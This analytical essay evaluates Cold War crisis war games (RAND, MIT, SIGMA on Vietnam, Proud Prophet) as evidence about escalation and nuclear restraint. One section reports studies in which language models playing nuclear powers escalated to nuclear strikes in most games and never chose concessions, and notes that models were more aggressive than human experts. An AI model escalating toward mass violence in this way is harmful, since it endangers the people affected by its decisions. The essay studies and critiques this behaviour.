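The intervention seems to weaken the game as evidence more than they allow. Without it, this crisis might have ended with Red accepting Blue's terms, so any escalation that followed is weak evidence that a real crisis would have continued. The format also creates pressure to intervene. Jones later made Control responsible for keeping the players focused on relevant problems throughout the game, and if a crisis ends early, the players have no more problems to work on. A series of such games will therefore tend to contain fewer early settlements than the players' own choices would have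 produced.

### How much of the escalation came from the design

Averch and Lavin blamed much of the teams' rapid escalation on limited communication. In a real crisis, ambassadors talk privately, and governments use informal agents whose words they can disown. The teams had only formal notes and the hot line, both of which passed through Control. They could not win over allies or smaller countries that Control was using to steer the game, and Control usually reported public opinion as divided. This left the teams few diplomatic options at each level of violence. Averch and Lavin thought a real crisis might escalate much more slowly.

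They were less sure that escalation would stop at a lower level. Both superpowers had committed their prestige in Europe so openly that a crisis there could escalate more easily than one in Africa or Asia, where their interests were more ambiguous and left more room to maneuver. On this view, much of the speed of escalation came from the design of RAND's games, but the level it reached may have been realistic.

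The three designs provide a rough check on part of this. Similar moves and doctrines appeared in all three games, although play ranged from two afternoons to two weeks, so a short schedule was probably not the main cause. But the comparison can't separate the effects of other features the games shared: a European setting, a locally weaker Blue, thin diplomacy, allies played by Control, and some of the same players. The North Flank Exercise would be the most useful case because its teams heard each other's plans in open seminar. If Blue escalated as far there as in the other games, ignorance of Red's military plans did not drive the escalation, but this can't be checked without a record of how far each game went.

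Researchers at RAND disagreed about the value of such evidence. Robert Levine, who had taken part in the European series, debated the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games with Jones and the strategist Thomas Schelling in a set of drafts that circulated in 1964. Levine worried, among other things, that readers would mistake a game's result for a confirmed policy conclusion. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), a blog post about the exchange, he still found the issues relevant enough to republish it in 1991. Averch and Lavin called crisis games poor predictors, doubted that games alone could support conclusions, and proposed using them to generate ideas to test by other methods.

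They also suggested that Control play the smaller countries until one country's choice became decisive, because a separate team for every country would have overwhelmed Control. Control could then hand that country to a new player with limited information, or follow a specialist's advice. They also wanted members of Red and Blue to meet face to face while Control listened. Jones later recommended a different method for games in which both teams move at once. Each team briefs a negotiator, and the two negotiators step out of their roles and write down together how the talks would have ended. They finish the game as members of Control, because each now knows too much about the other side's plans to rejoin their own team.

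## Nuclear restraint among senior players in the games of 1958–72

Averch and Lavin left no record of whether anyone used a nuclear weapon in RAND's European games, but *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) draws on the archives of 26 American political-military games held between 1958 and 1972. The players, who included senior officials and officers, seldom used nuclear weapons. They feared retaliation, worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better, and they hardly ever gave a moral reason.

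### Nine games at MIT, and Berlin in 1961

Lincoln Bloomfield's group at MIT ran nine games for senior players between 1958 and 1964. The second, POLEX II, took place in September 1960 and shows how reluctant such players could be to fight at all. *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes the game's scenario, a revolt against a pro-Western government in a poor country. The Soviet Union had backed the rebels at once, and the government was calling for American help. Red had to act as Soviet leaders probably would, while Blue was free to depart from the Eisenhower administration's policy. Red, Blue and Control each had a military adviser. If fighting broke out, the three advisers would quickly estimate how the first days had gone, so that the political play could continue.

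Both teams avoided a military confrontation. The umpires wanted to study the use of force, so over the second night they moved the scenario forward in time and told each side that its position would erode unacceptably unless it at least considered sending in troops. The game ended with fighting under way. Because the umpires had pushed the teams toward fighting, the teams' earlier reluctance is better evidence of their judgment than the fighting is.

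Thomas Schelling ran games about the Berlin crisis in 1961, while it was under way, at the request of Walt Rostow, Kennedy's deputy national security adviser. During the Cuban missile crisis the next year, the Pentagon aide John McNaughton remarked that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Ludvik (2019), reviewing Pauly's study in *Article Review 120*, repeats the remark as a sign that such games resemble real crises closely enough to learn from, though it is only one player's impression.

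The MIT players felt much the same. In *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley (1965) received replies from 82 of the 148 participants, and almost two thirds of the respondents called their involvement extreme or intense. Of the 25 people they interviewed in person, 76 percent could still recall at least the game's research objective and its crisis, in some cases after six years. The respondents matched the whole group in occupation, team role and other background traits, although players who had found the games dull may have been less inclined to reply. Intense involvement might make players more cautious, as Emery argued about RAND's social scientists in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, but it might also make them keener to win.

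A fifth of the respondents complained that scenarios set several years ahead were hard to grasp. Barringer and Whaley concluded that players fall back on their assumptions about the present. The games are therefore better evidence of how officials thought about nuclear weapons at the time than of how they would have acted in the scenario's future.

### The reasons players gave

Pauly adapted a method from Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist who had looked for "taboo talk" in historical records, meaning signs that leaders thought nuclear weapons were simply off limits. He looked for five kinds of talk. The records suited this purpose because players had debated and explained their decisions after the games, and because government secrecy rules mostly covered data on real weapons and left the players' deliberations alone. Ludvik reports how many games contained each reason:

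| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | What a player might say | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The other side would retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality | We have no military need for them | 9 |
| Reputation | Other countries would think worse of us | 8 |
| Ethics | It would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent | Others would feel freer to use them later | 1 |

A game could count under more than one reason. Players mentioned only retaliation in five games and only practicality in one, SIGMA I 64, a Pentagon game about Vietnam. The other three reasons never appeared alone, so Ludvik objects that the records don't show whether any of them alone would have stopped a player.

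He also found roughly a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. In EPSILON 72, players reported that none of them saw a real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced. They also said nobody would promise that the conflict would not escalate, or that the United States would gain anything worth having if it did. Pauly coded the passage as deterrence, but the first point sounds like practicality. In DETEX, players could not see how nuclear bombing would deter another attack. Pauly coded that as ambiguous, though it too could count as practicality.

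Counting both passages as practicality would raise its total from 9 to 11, just below deterrence's 12. The totals are therefore too close to conclude safely that fear of retaliation mattered more than doubts about military usefulness. The low count for ethics is more reliable. Ludvik gives it as three in one place and two in another, but recoding a few passages would not bring either figure near the other totals. He takes the low count as a sign that most policymakers did not share a moral taboo.

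That conclusion goes a little too far. Officials may keep moral objections to themselves in front of colleagues, or turn them into arguments that sound more professional. Worry about reputation also depends indirectly on morality, because using a nuclear weapon damages a country's standing only if other people think it wrong or reckless. The records show that senior players rarely argued from morality, but not what they would have felt free to do if nobody else had objected.

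### Did the scenarios tempt anyone to launch?

The players' nuclear restraint means little if the scenario gave them no reason to use nuclear weapons. Ludvik complains that even the appendix to Pauly's article describes most of the scenarios in only a few words. His example is POLEX I, the earliest game in the sample, which the appendix describes as a "Poland crisis". NATO did not intervene when Soviet troops invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and few would find it puzzling that it did not use nuclear weapons.

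POLEX I, the 1958 Endicott House game, was about a coup in Poland. Bloomfield's view that such a coup need not lead to fighting is a reason to give the game very little weight as a case of nuclear restraint.

DETEX should count for much more because its designers had tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, and Blue's policymakers still saw no good purpose for them. EPSILON 72 is similarly useful because the players discussed nuclear weapons at length before concluding that nobody could vouch for the consequences.

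The sample also includes opponents with and without nuclear weapons. Against those without them, players could fear retaliation only from an ally such as the Soviet Union, so they had to find other reasons for restraint or had none. Counting all 26 games alike probably overstates how often players resisted a serious temptation. Estimating by how much would require checking the original records for what a nuclear strike might have gained in each game.

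### Officials and undergraduates

Pauly also compared the senior players with students who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. According to Ludvik, the senior players were much more cautious. He considers this one of the study's two most solid findings and a warning to researchers who use public opinion surveys to explain why governments have not used nuclear weapons.

It is less clear why the officials showed more restraint than the students. Officials had spent years around real forces and war plans, and their colleagues would remember if they started a nuclear war in a weekend game at Endicott House, a risk students did not face. But the Stanford games were similar to the official ones, not identical, and differences in scenarios or rules could account for part of the gap. Senior players were also not always restrained, since a 1983 game with very senior players ended in nuclear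 war.

### Twenty-one games between language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used language models instead of human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, which he based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union of about 1958 to 1962, the years of the first MIT games. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games in all.

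Both models moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The thirty possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Actions at nuclear levels had a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which raised the chosen action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was accidental.

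At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), and 76 percent of games reached threats against cities or worse. The exception must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond signaling in forty turns. Some of the strikes may have been accidents, because the accident rule could turn a nuclear threat into an attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices.

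Eight of the thirty options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Nuclear threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear-level moves.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost every game to both rivals and used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of them. When the game had a fixed end after 12 to 20 turns, it used them in all eight of its games and won six. Payne suggests that its training had made it reluctant to escalate, but only until defeat looked certain. He concedes that he can't fully isolate the deadline's effect, because the scenarios with deadlines also described more desperate situations.

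Payne reads the results as a challenge to the idea of a nuclear taboo, and thinks the models may lack the fear that restrained human leaders. But Pauly's senior players hardly spoke of a taboo either. Both the officials and the models mainly discussed how useful nuclear weapons would be, and they reached opposite conclusions about using them, possibly because the weapons were much more useful in Payne's game.

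### What the rules rewarded

On each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap. Payne assigned every action a value that the models did not see: 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 850 for a threat against cities. Until someone had used a nuclear weapon, the threat against cities counted as only 350. He meant this rule to preserve the firebreak, but it also gave players a reason to cross it, since the first nuclear strike more than doubled the value of that threat.

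In Payne's game, a large enough lead in territory ended play immediately, so a model could win with a nuclear strike and never face retaliation on the next turn. The game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out attacks simultaneously. Nuclear combat reduced both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. Fear of retaliation was the most common reason for restraint in Pauly's games, and Payne's rules removed much of the basis for that fear. The RAND mathematicians' game had a similar fault because its table capped the damage from hydrogen bombs.

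The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, Payne told each side that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitating would mean annihilation. In another, he told the players that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was the destruction of their state. In a third, the players would lose their allies if they backed down.

Payne anticipates the objection that he primed the models to refight the Cold War. Each model played both states and kept the same habits as either one, while the three models behaved very differently from each other under identical rules. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it does not show that the models would have escalated so far in a game that did not reward escalation.

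In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), analysts at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, ran a game closer to the older free-form ones. They placed AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let them write their own moves and set their own goals. The players avoided war, although they staged some nuclear demonstrations. In a second version Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again found a way out. The game went nuclear in a third version, where Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

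League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell which of their departures from Payne's design made the difference. The objective is the obvious candidate, because it seems to be the only thing that changed between the second version and the third. The results also suggest that models can use nuclear weapons without being given a menu of escalating options.

Panda and Reddie put more weight on the models' training data. Strategists have written a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about how to accept a defeat or stop a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. The discussions Pauly found in the archives were private too. The explanation is plausible, but it can't be complete, because models trained on similar material showed restraint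 in League and Dawson's first two versions and in GPT-5.2's game against itself.

No people played Payne's game, so it can't show whether officials would have behaved better under the same rules. A 2024 study he cites comes closer. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to the scenario's wording. This is some reason to think the players matter as well as the rules, at least for the models of that time.

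League and Dawson propose to test the rules directly, using one model and one scenario, and estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. Some runs would offer a menu of moves and others would allow free-form moves. Players would set their own goals in some runs and be assigned goals in others. Officials could never play that many games, but even a handful of human teams in each version would help to show how much of the restraint in the Cold War games came from the people and how much from the kind of game.

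## The SIGMA games on Vietnam, 1962–67

Between 1962 and 1967 the Joint War Games Agency, which ran games for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, simulated the conflict in Southeast Asia in a series code-named SIGMA. As in RAND's European games, Blue faced an opponent that would not back down, but this one was North Vietnam, a poor country without nuclear weapons. The most important games took place while Washington was deciding whether to bomb North Vietnam. In one game after another, Blue bombed it, Hanoi responded by sending more soldiers into South Vietnam, and Blue ended up in a larger war that it could neither win nor leave without losing face.

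The Hoover Institution's *To War or Not to War* (2024), a panel discussion among historians of the war, counts ten games in all. These five have the clearest records:

| Game | Played | Subject | Players and moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-62 | February 1962 | Laos, with the fighting spreading to Vietnam | Two teams of about four; four moves |
| I-64 | April 6–9, 1964 | Bombing the North to save the South | Three teams of about fifteen; two moves |
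| II-64 | September 8–17, 1964 | The same, in a larger war | Senior officials directing working teams; three senior sessions |
| II-65 | July 26–30, 1965 | Sending a large American ground force | Lieutenant colonels to major generals; three moves |
| I-66 | September 13–22, 1966 | De-escalation and negotiation | Senior officials |

Much of what followed had already appeared in the first game. Its Red team said afterward that it had meant "to win even though it might take years", while Blue seemed to want only to avoid losing. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) also quotes the game's lesson that American troops, once sent, "will be there for some time".

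### The theory of graduated pressure

By early 1964 the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, were gaining ground, and the Saigon government had just suffered its second coup in three months. Walt Rostow, now head of policy planning at the State Department, proposed putting pressure on North Vietnam. He argued that a credible threat to bomb its industry would make Hanoi order the Viet Cong to scale back the insurgency. In *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, Harold Ford, a CIA officer who played in SIGMA I-64, quotes Rostow's reasoning that Ho Chi Minh had factories to protect and was "no longer a guerrilla fighter with nothing to lose".

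The argument depended on four assumptions. Hanoi had to control the insurgency closely enough to stop it and value its factories more than winning the South. A limited attack had to convince Hanoi that worse would follow. And the Saigon government had to be strong enough to survive once the insurgents lost outside help.

Officials called gradual escalation "graduated pressure". Its advocates wanted to begin with a few targets because they thought a threat works only while there is something left to destroy. They expected Hanoi to consider the factories it could still lose and give in. (Some proposals for stopping a rival's AI program by stepwise sabotage rest on similar reasoning.) On the Hoover panel, the historian Mark Moyar traced graduated pressure largely to Thomas Schelling, who had run the Berlin games of 1961. Many of the military chiefs thought it was the wrong way to send a message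 and wanted to hit North Vietnam hard from the start.

An interagency group under Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, spent about two weeks examining Rostow's proposal and rejected most of it in March 1964. The group thought Hanoi cared more about ruling all of Vietnam than about its own industry, and would respond to American escalation by escalating too. It also advised deciding in advance how much the United States was willing to sacrifice, since a failed bombing campaign would leave Washington looking for a graceful way out. Two days before the report was sent on, President Johnson had approved preparations to bomb the North on thirty days' notice.

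### April 1964

The Joint War Games Agency ran SIGMA I-64 three weeks after the president's order. According to a summary in the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, the game's purpose was to test America's proposed strategies in an escalating conflict. The Blue team played the United States and South Vietnam, Red played North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow played China. Most players were lieutenant colonels, colonels and brigadier generals, or civilians of similar rank. Intelligence officers served on the Blue and Red teams and in Control.

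The scenario opened in an imaginary June with the capture of an American pilot. Some of Blue's players firmly believed in victory through air power, and Blue escalated against the North. By late July in the game, Ho Chi Minh had flown to New York in peasant clothes and addressed the United Nations in fluent English. He showed photographs of civilians killed by American bombs. Some of the photographs were fakes, but in the scenario millions of people were impressed and shocked.

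By the end, North Vietnam had taken heavy bombing and was sending many more troops into the South. Blue's remaining choices were to greatly expand the war against the North, which might bring in China as in Korea, or to de-escalate and lose credibility. The game stopped without a decision.

One conclusion was that the Viet Cong needed only about 15 tons of supplies a day. If a truck carries three tons, that is five trucks a day, so bombers would have had to stop nearly all the traffic to make a difference. Schneider and Ganz also quote a 1964 game director's judgment that North Vietnam "could absorb any quantity of punishment" and keep up the pressure. But the full remark is about what South Vietnam could then deliver by air and commando raids, not an American bombing campaign, so it is weaker evidence against such a campaign than it sounds.

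A week later, two of the CIA players, Ford and a colleague from the clandestine service, wrote to their director, John McCone. They objected to the "facile assumptions" made during the game, above all that bombing would make Hanoi call off the Viet Cong. They wrote that the insurgents drew most of their strength from the South, so even cutting off Hanoi's support would not assure victory.

### September 1964

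In August Navy planes struck the North Vietnamese coast, and Congress passed the Tonkin Gulf Resolution, which authorized the president to use force. The agency held SIGMA II-64 the next month, and its players were far more senior. Each side had a policy team of high officials and a working team that prepared its choices and briefed it. Blue's policy team included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser; General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs; General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force; and Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense. Henry Rowen, the aide who had recommended political gaming to the Pentagon, played Ho Chi Minh.

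The scenario began on April 12, 1965, with American Marines already at Da Nang and the South Vietnamese army divided by riots. Blue mobilized part of its reserves, sent an infantry division and an airborne brigade to South Vietnam, and put more forces into Thailand. It refused its Pacific commander's request for authority to use tactical nuclear weapons in an extreme case. Red avoided fighting the American forces directly. The Viet Cong shelled the airfields the Americans were using, while Red worked to undermine the Saigon government and weaken Thailand's support for the United States. A Chinese division moved into North Vietnam.

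Blue called up six more divisions and attacked from the air. Control credited Blue with destroying every North Vietnamese target on the game's initial list, but the infiltration continued. In the second session Blue mined Haiphong harbor and bombed more airfields and bridges, a machine-tool plant and the concrete factories. Red leaked to the world's press that Washington might use nuclear weapons. In late May on the game's calendar, Red's forces overran an American battalion in Laos.

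By the last session Blue was planning landings in North Vietnam and air strikes on China. Its members disagreed about using nuclear weapons against Chinese targets, including China's nuclear facilities. On the first day, Control had ruled out both a nuclear strike by Blue and the entry of Chinese troops into the fighting, so the game is weaker evidence than it might have been of whether these players would have held back.

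Robert Myers, a CIA participant, concluded that bombing would have a limited effect and that even five American divisions would not materially change the situation. According to Ford's longer history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, Myers asked how the United States, reluctant to use nuclear weapons, could win such a war if bombing would not work.

### How Hanoi's players defeated the theory

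In the European games, Red had matched Blue's moves in kind, but Hanoi's players could not bomb the United States, so they answered air attacks with infantry. Each part of that response contradicted one of the assumptions behind graduated pressure.

The Red team, playing North Vietnam, began by accepting the damage from bombing. The country's economy was mostly farming, in villages that largely fed themselves, and it got much of its equipment from abroad. Losing its few factories hurt but did not threaten the government or stop the war. The bombing also used up Blue's leverage, because once Blue had destroyed everything on its target list, the only targets left to threaten were in cities, in harbors full of foreign ships, or in China.

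Red then escalated on the ground by sending large numbers of North Vietnamese regulars into the Central Highlands of South Vietnam, according to an article by the historian H. R. McMaster quoted in the blog post *Sigma I-64 and Sigma II-64* (2009). Blue then had to commit troops or let Saigon lose. It also had to guard its air bases once the Viet Cong began to shell them. A campaign that Blue had chosen partly because it seemed less demanding than a ground war therefore led to one.

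Blue's obvious reply was to invade the North early, but its players remembered the Korean War and feared that China would send an army south. The sanctuaries in Laos and Cambodia also protected Red, because Blue could reach them only by widening the war.

After that, Red could wait. Each month of stalemate brought Blue more casualties, more spending and less support at home, while Hanoi's players had decided at the outset that they could take years. Blue's threat of future pain had little effect on them because they had already accepted that pain as part of winning. Red could read Blue's signals correctly, understand that Blue was offering to stop the bombing in return for an end to the insurgency, and still decide that this was too much to give up.

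This reading of Hanoi came from Americans, who might have been wrong, just as the European games' Red teams were probably bolder than real Soviet leaders. RAND's interviews with nearly 150 Viet Cong prisoners and defectors gave it some independent support. According to the Hoover Institution, RAND concluded that the Viet Cong were highly motivated and saw the Americans as new colonialists. Jacquelyn Schneider, who moderated the panel, suggested that this study shaped how Red and Control portrayed the Viet Cong. That is doubtful for the April game at least, because RAND presented its findings after the Tonkin Gulf incidents.

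### Congress and public opinion

The April report said that a bombing policy would need "strong backing by US public opinion and Congress". It predicted trouble over the morality and legality of an undeclared war, and difficulty proving how far outside communists were involved. In SIGMA II-64, the forces Blue wanted would also require the president to declare a national emergency, and the growing call-up would reduce support at home. The players thought only another incident as prominent as the one in the Tonkin Gulf would justify such a step.

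Ford and his colleague, who had played in the April game, told McCone that it had seriously underestimated public, congressional and world opinion, although later accounts often credit the games with foreseeing mass protest against the war. People would worry, they wrote, that Washington was risking a major war for a society "that did not seem anxious to save itself". In 1966 Control similarly argued that public opinion might matter more than Blue had allowed. American officials playing their own government seem to have found it harder to imagine resistance from American voters than from Hanoi.

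The best-known forecast is the hardest to trace. McMaster writes that the game ended after five years of fighting with 500,000 American troops in Vietnam. But SIGMA II-64 covered a far shorter period, and according to the Hoover panel's introduction, the games usually spanned two to four months. William Sullivan, a diplomat who played on Red in April 1964, recalled a 1963 game that ended this way, with draft riots at home. However, a 1966 bulletin of the Joint War Games Agency lists the 1963 game as canceled, and Schneider's team has not found a report of it. The figure should be given little weight until someone finds the page on which it appears.

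### Who believed the results

A few weeks after SIGMA I-64, Under Secretary of State George Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air strikes "in the face of a recently played war game" that showed they would not work. According to the CIA history, there is no sign that Rusk replied. After the Second World War, Ball had studied the limited effects of Allied bombing on Germany, so he was easy to convince, and the game mainly gave him another argument against air strikes.

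Schneider and Ganz's claim that the games also made McCone lose confidence in bombing is harder to accept. In early March 1964, before that year's first game, McCone wrote that bombing the North would not win the war unless the Saigon government grew stronger. By late May, after the April game, he favored strikes and wanted to "go in hard and not limit our action to pinpricks". He attended only one session of SIGMA II-64, and a former assistant recalled that he "hated all war games". In April 1965 he warned the administration that its modest bombing would not force Hanoi to yield and that more and more American troops would follow. This warning agrees with the games' finding about gradual pressure, but he recommended a sudden, large attack, which the games had not tested.

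On the last day of the April game, with Ford present, LeMay "furiously charged that the game had been rigged". Critics of the series complained that it did not give "sufficient weight to airpower". Bundy called the conclusions "too harsh", and McNamara thought the games put human emotion above rational calculation of damage.

The charge against Control has some merit. Control decided what each air raid achieved, and the CIA, whose officers helped staff Control in April, had doubted for years that pressure on the North would save the South. In October 1964 an official intelligence estimate judged that gradually heavier air attacks would probably lead Hanoi to suspend its attacks in the South for a time and renew them later. The State Department's analysts dissented and expected Hanoi to step up the fighting at once. A game more favorable to Blue, in which Red paused, would therefore have been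 defensible, though the pause would still not have ended the insurgency.

But bias about bomb damage can't explain the September result, because Control gave Blue every target on the initial list. Blue failed because Red's players chose to carry on. These players were not all civilians with a low opinion of air power. Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, reports that Wheeler, as the Army's chief of staff, led a team playing North Vietnam and made clear he would not have given in. Kempster dates this to late summer, when Wheeler already chaired the Joint Chiefs and other records put him on Blue. This may have happened in the April game, or Kempster may have confused Wheeler with Harold Johnson, the new chief of staff, who played on Red in September. Either way, the Army's chief of staff seems to have played on the North Vietnamese side.

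McNamara's objection misses the point in dispute. Rostow's theory was about how much Hanoi would mind losing its factories, and analysts could not settle that by calculating how many a raid would destroy. A stronger objection would have been that an American official's guess at Ho Chi Minh's resolve proves nothing by itself. Bundy could reasonably think the outcome unlikely, but he left no known account of where he thought the players had gone wrong.

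Moyar's criticism is more useful. On the panel he said that the series mostly examined graduated pressure and should have tried much heavier bombing and an invasion of the North. SIGMA II-64 did include heavy bombing and ended with plans for landings, but Blue escalated in stages, after Red had moved its troops and prepared its air defenses. No game started with the overwhelming 16-day campaign that LeMay wanted. The games are therefore evidence against the gradual policy that the government later chose, but they didn't test a sudden campaign. According to Schneider, they also assumed that losing Vietnam would topple its neighbors, which made withdrawal look worse than it might have if the games had tested that belief.

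Schneider and Ganz stress that the findings stayed the same although scenarios, rules and players changed. This is only partly reassuring, because the same agency ran the whole series and drew on much the same intelligence, so a mistaken belief about Hanoi could have passed from one game to the next. Schneider told the panel that a hundred or two hundred more runs might have produced very different outcomes.

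### Did the president know?

Nobody has shown that President Johnson saw the results. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that they went further than McNamara. Kempster reports Robert Johnson's belief that the president had probably read the results of the 1964 study and its game, but the CIA history found no indication that the study group's judgments reached top policymakers. A 286-page folder at the LBJ Presidential Library, *JCS -- SIGMA I-'66, Game Documentation, 9/66* (1966), comes from the White House's national security files. It shows that papers from a later game reached the president's staff, but not that he saw them.

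The gap matters less than it may seem, because McGeorge Bundy had played in SIGMA II-64 and advised the president constantly. But no senior official who had seen the game both believed its result and was willing to press it. The intelligence panel that reviewed the bombing options in November 1964 also lacked a senior advocate. It doubted that bombing would work, but Rusk, McNamara and William Bundy, who chaired the working group, did not mention its doubts when they met the president.

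The following summer, SIGMA II-65 was played too late to influence the president's decision to send more troops. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* dates the game to July 26–30, and the president announced his decision on July 28. In the game, Blue's team proposed sending about 250,000 men to hunt down Viet Cong units. The agency had planned for senior officials to discuss the game for several hours, but they cut the session to thirty minutes. The director complained about this in three paragraphs of the final report.

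Schneider suspects that the earlier games also served to keep the Joint Chiefs occupied until after the 1964 election. She relies on William Bundy's later description of that spring's planning as an "emotional safety valve" for people who might otherwise have pushed the president to act. Bundy was describing the planning as a whole, so his remark is weak evidence about why anyone ordered a particular game, though it does fit a president who wanted to keep the war quiet until November.

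It is also unclear what the findings on bombing would have changed for Johnson. "I have never felt that this war will be won from the air," he cabled his ambassador in Saigon in December 1964. He wanted more American troops on the ground instead. Myers's warning from SIGMA II-64, that several divisions would make little difference either, was more relevant to that plan.

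## Proud Prophet, 1983

In 1983, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs secretly made Blue's main decisions in Proud Prophet, a game about a war between NATO and the Soviet Union. Senior players had seldom used nuclear weapons in earlier games, but this one ended in all-out nuclear war. Too little evidence is public to support the frequent claim that the game proved a nuclear war cannot stay limited, or the claim by some writers that it changed American strategy.

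### A redacted report and three accounts

The Pentagon has released a heavily redacted version of the game's after-action report. The report calls its conclusions tentative, and the released text lacks the detailed findings. Nearly everything public about the course of the fighting comes from three people. Paul Bracken, a Yale political scientist who was the game's chronicler, wrote about it in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012). Phillip Karber, a defense analyst who helped create and run the game, described it in a 2022 interview. The journalist William Langewiesche wrote about it in the *New York Times*. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (2026), an article by the retired Pentagon official Frank Jones, draws on all three.

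Of these sources, only Bracken and Karber took part in the game. Karber had the closest view of Blue's decisions, but he also had the most reason to believe that his game mattered. War Room cites Karber and Langewiesche together for the sequence of attacks, so it is unclear which details have two independent sources and which come from Karber alone.

### Schelling's proposal

The idea came from Thomas Schelling. He had wanted to run a superpower crisis exercise under Kennedy, but McNamara opposed it. Schelling ran games about Berlin in 1961, so McNamara presumably objected to a larger game or one with more senior players. In November 1981 Schelling met Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense, and General David Jones, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They discussed a game that would test existing war plans, above all those for defending NATO, under the stress of a crisis. The secretary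 and the chairman would take part themselves.

The Soviet Union had modernized its forces quickly, and Weinberger could use such a game to weigh the competing strategies that Pentagon officials and outside experts were offering him. He had put Karber in charge of a new center at the National Defense University, where a small staff analyzed those strategies for him.

Weinberger agreed to play but wanted to hide it. He thought the other players would behave differently if they knew, and he feared that a leak would alert Moscow at a tense time. Karber stood in for him, and Ray Sitton, a retired Air Force general, stood in for General John Vessey, who had replaced Jones as chairman. In accounts where Weinberger orders a strike, most of the players would have seen the order come from Karber.

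Preparation took a year and a half and included a trial run and a separate game about mobilizing industry. Play began on June 13, 1983, and ran around the clock for twelve days within a seven-week period. More than 200 people from the armed forces, the military commands, the CIA and the State Department took part.

Schelling directed Control. Red's players included Pentagon staff and intelligence analysts, who worked from Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Blue used a modified version of the real American nuclear war plan and NATO's official strategy, the 1967 document MC 14/3.

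That strategy had three stages. In "direct defense", NATO would try to stop an attack at the level of fighting the enemy had chosen. If that failed, it would move to "deliberate escalation" and raise the intensity of the war, if necessary with a few nuclear weapons, to persuade the enemy to stop. The last stage was "general nuclear response", a massive attack on the enemy's nuclear forces, other military targets and, "as required", cities.

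The middle stage depended on the idea that a nuclear war could stay small. James Schlesinger, a defense secretary in the 1970s, had defended that idea to senators. According to Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War*, he told them that a limited strike might cause hundreds of thousands of civilian casualties, against tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out war. When they doubted this, he returned with computer calculations that put civilian deaths at about 800,000 if the Soviets attacked each of America's 1,054 missile silos with one warhead, assuming that people had extensive civil defenses and used them. The calculations covered only that attack, not what the two governments would do next, which Proud Prophet could explore.

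### From Bonn to general nuclear war

According to the after-action report, Red carried out a long deception plan before the fighting to hide its preparations for war from Blue. Unlike the crises in many other games, the war therefore did not grow out of a misunderstanding, though Red's leaders may not have wanted a nuclear war.

Red's first attack used a biological agent against Bonn, the West German capital. NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. Red probably meant the attack to weaken NATO before an invasion rather than to send a signal, since a victim that can't identify its attacker can't tell what the attacker wants. Blue then took the attack as a sign that an invasion was coming and put its forces into defensive positions along the whole West German border. Soviet and allied armies soon invaded.

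NATO's line held, though it was weak in the north. Red then used chemical weapons on NATO's air bases to reduce air attacks on Soviet tanks. The attack also crossed a threshold, but no public account records whether Red meant it as a warning or Blue took it as one. Blue did not use nuclear weapons until Red's forces began to break through, which suggests that the state of the battle mattered more to Weinberger than the chemical attack.

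Weinberger ordered the use of a limited number of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. They were meant to stop the advancing troops and, under NATO's strategy, to show Moscow that the alliance would escalate if the attack continued. American planners assumed that Soviet leaders would then accept a ceasefire. Instead, Red fired nuclear weapons of the same kind to stop NATO's reinforcements from reaching the front. Red seems to have treated Blue's shells as the start of a nuclear phase in the battle and used that phase for its own military purposes.

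The front stabilized. Limited nuclear use then had its best chance of ending the war, since neither army was advancing and each side had shown that it would use nuclear weapons. But both sides escalated to theater nuclear weapons, which have a longer range and were meant for use within a region such as Europe. The strikes hit ports, bridges and other infrastructure across Western and Central Europe, with especially heavy damage in Poland. Armies depend on ports and bridges for reinforcements and supplies, so each side had reason to see the strikes as an attempt to win the war, whatever limits the other had set itself.

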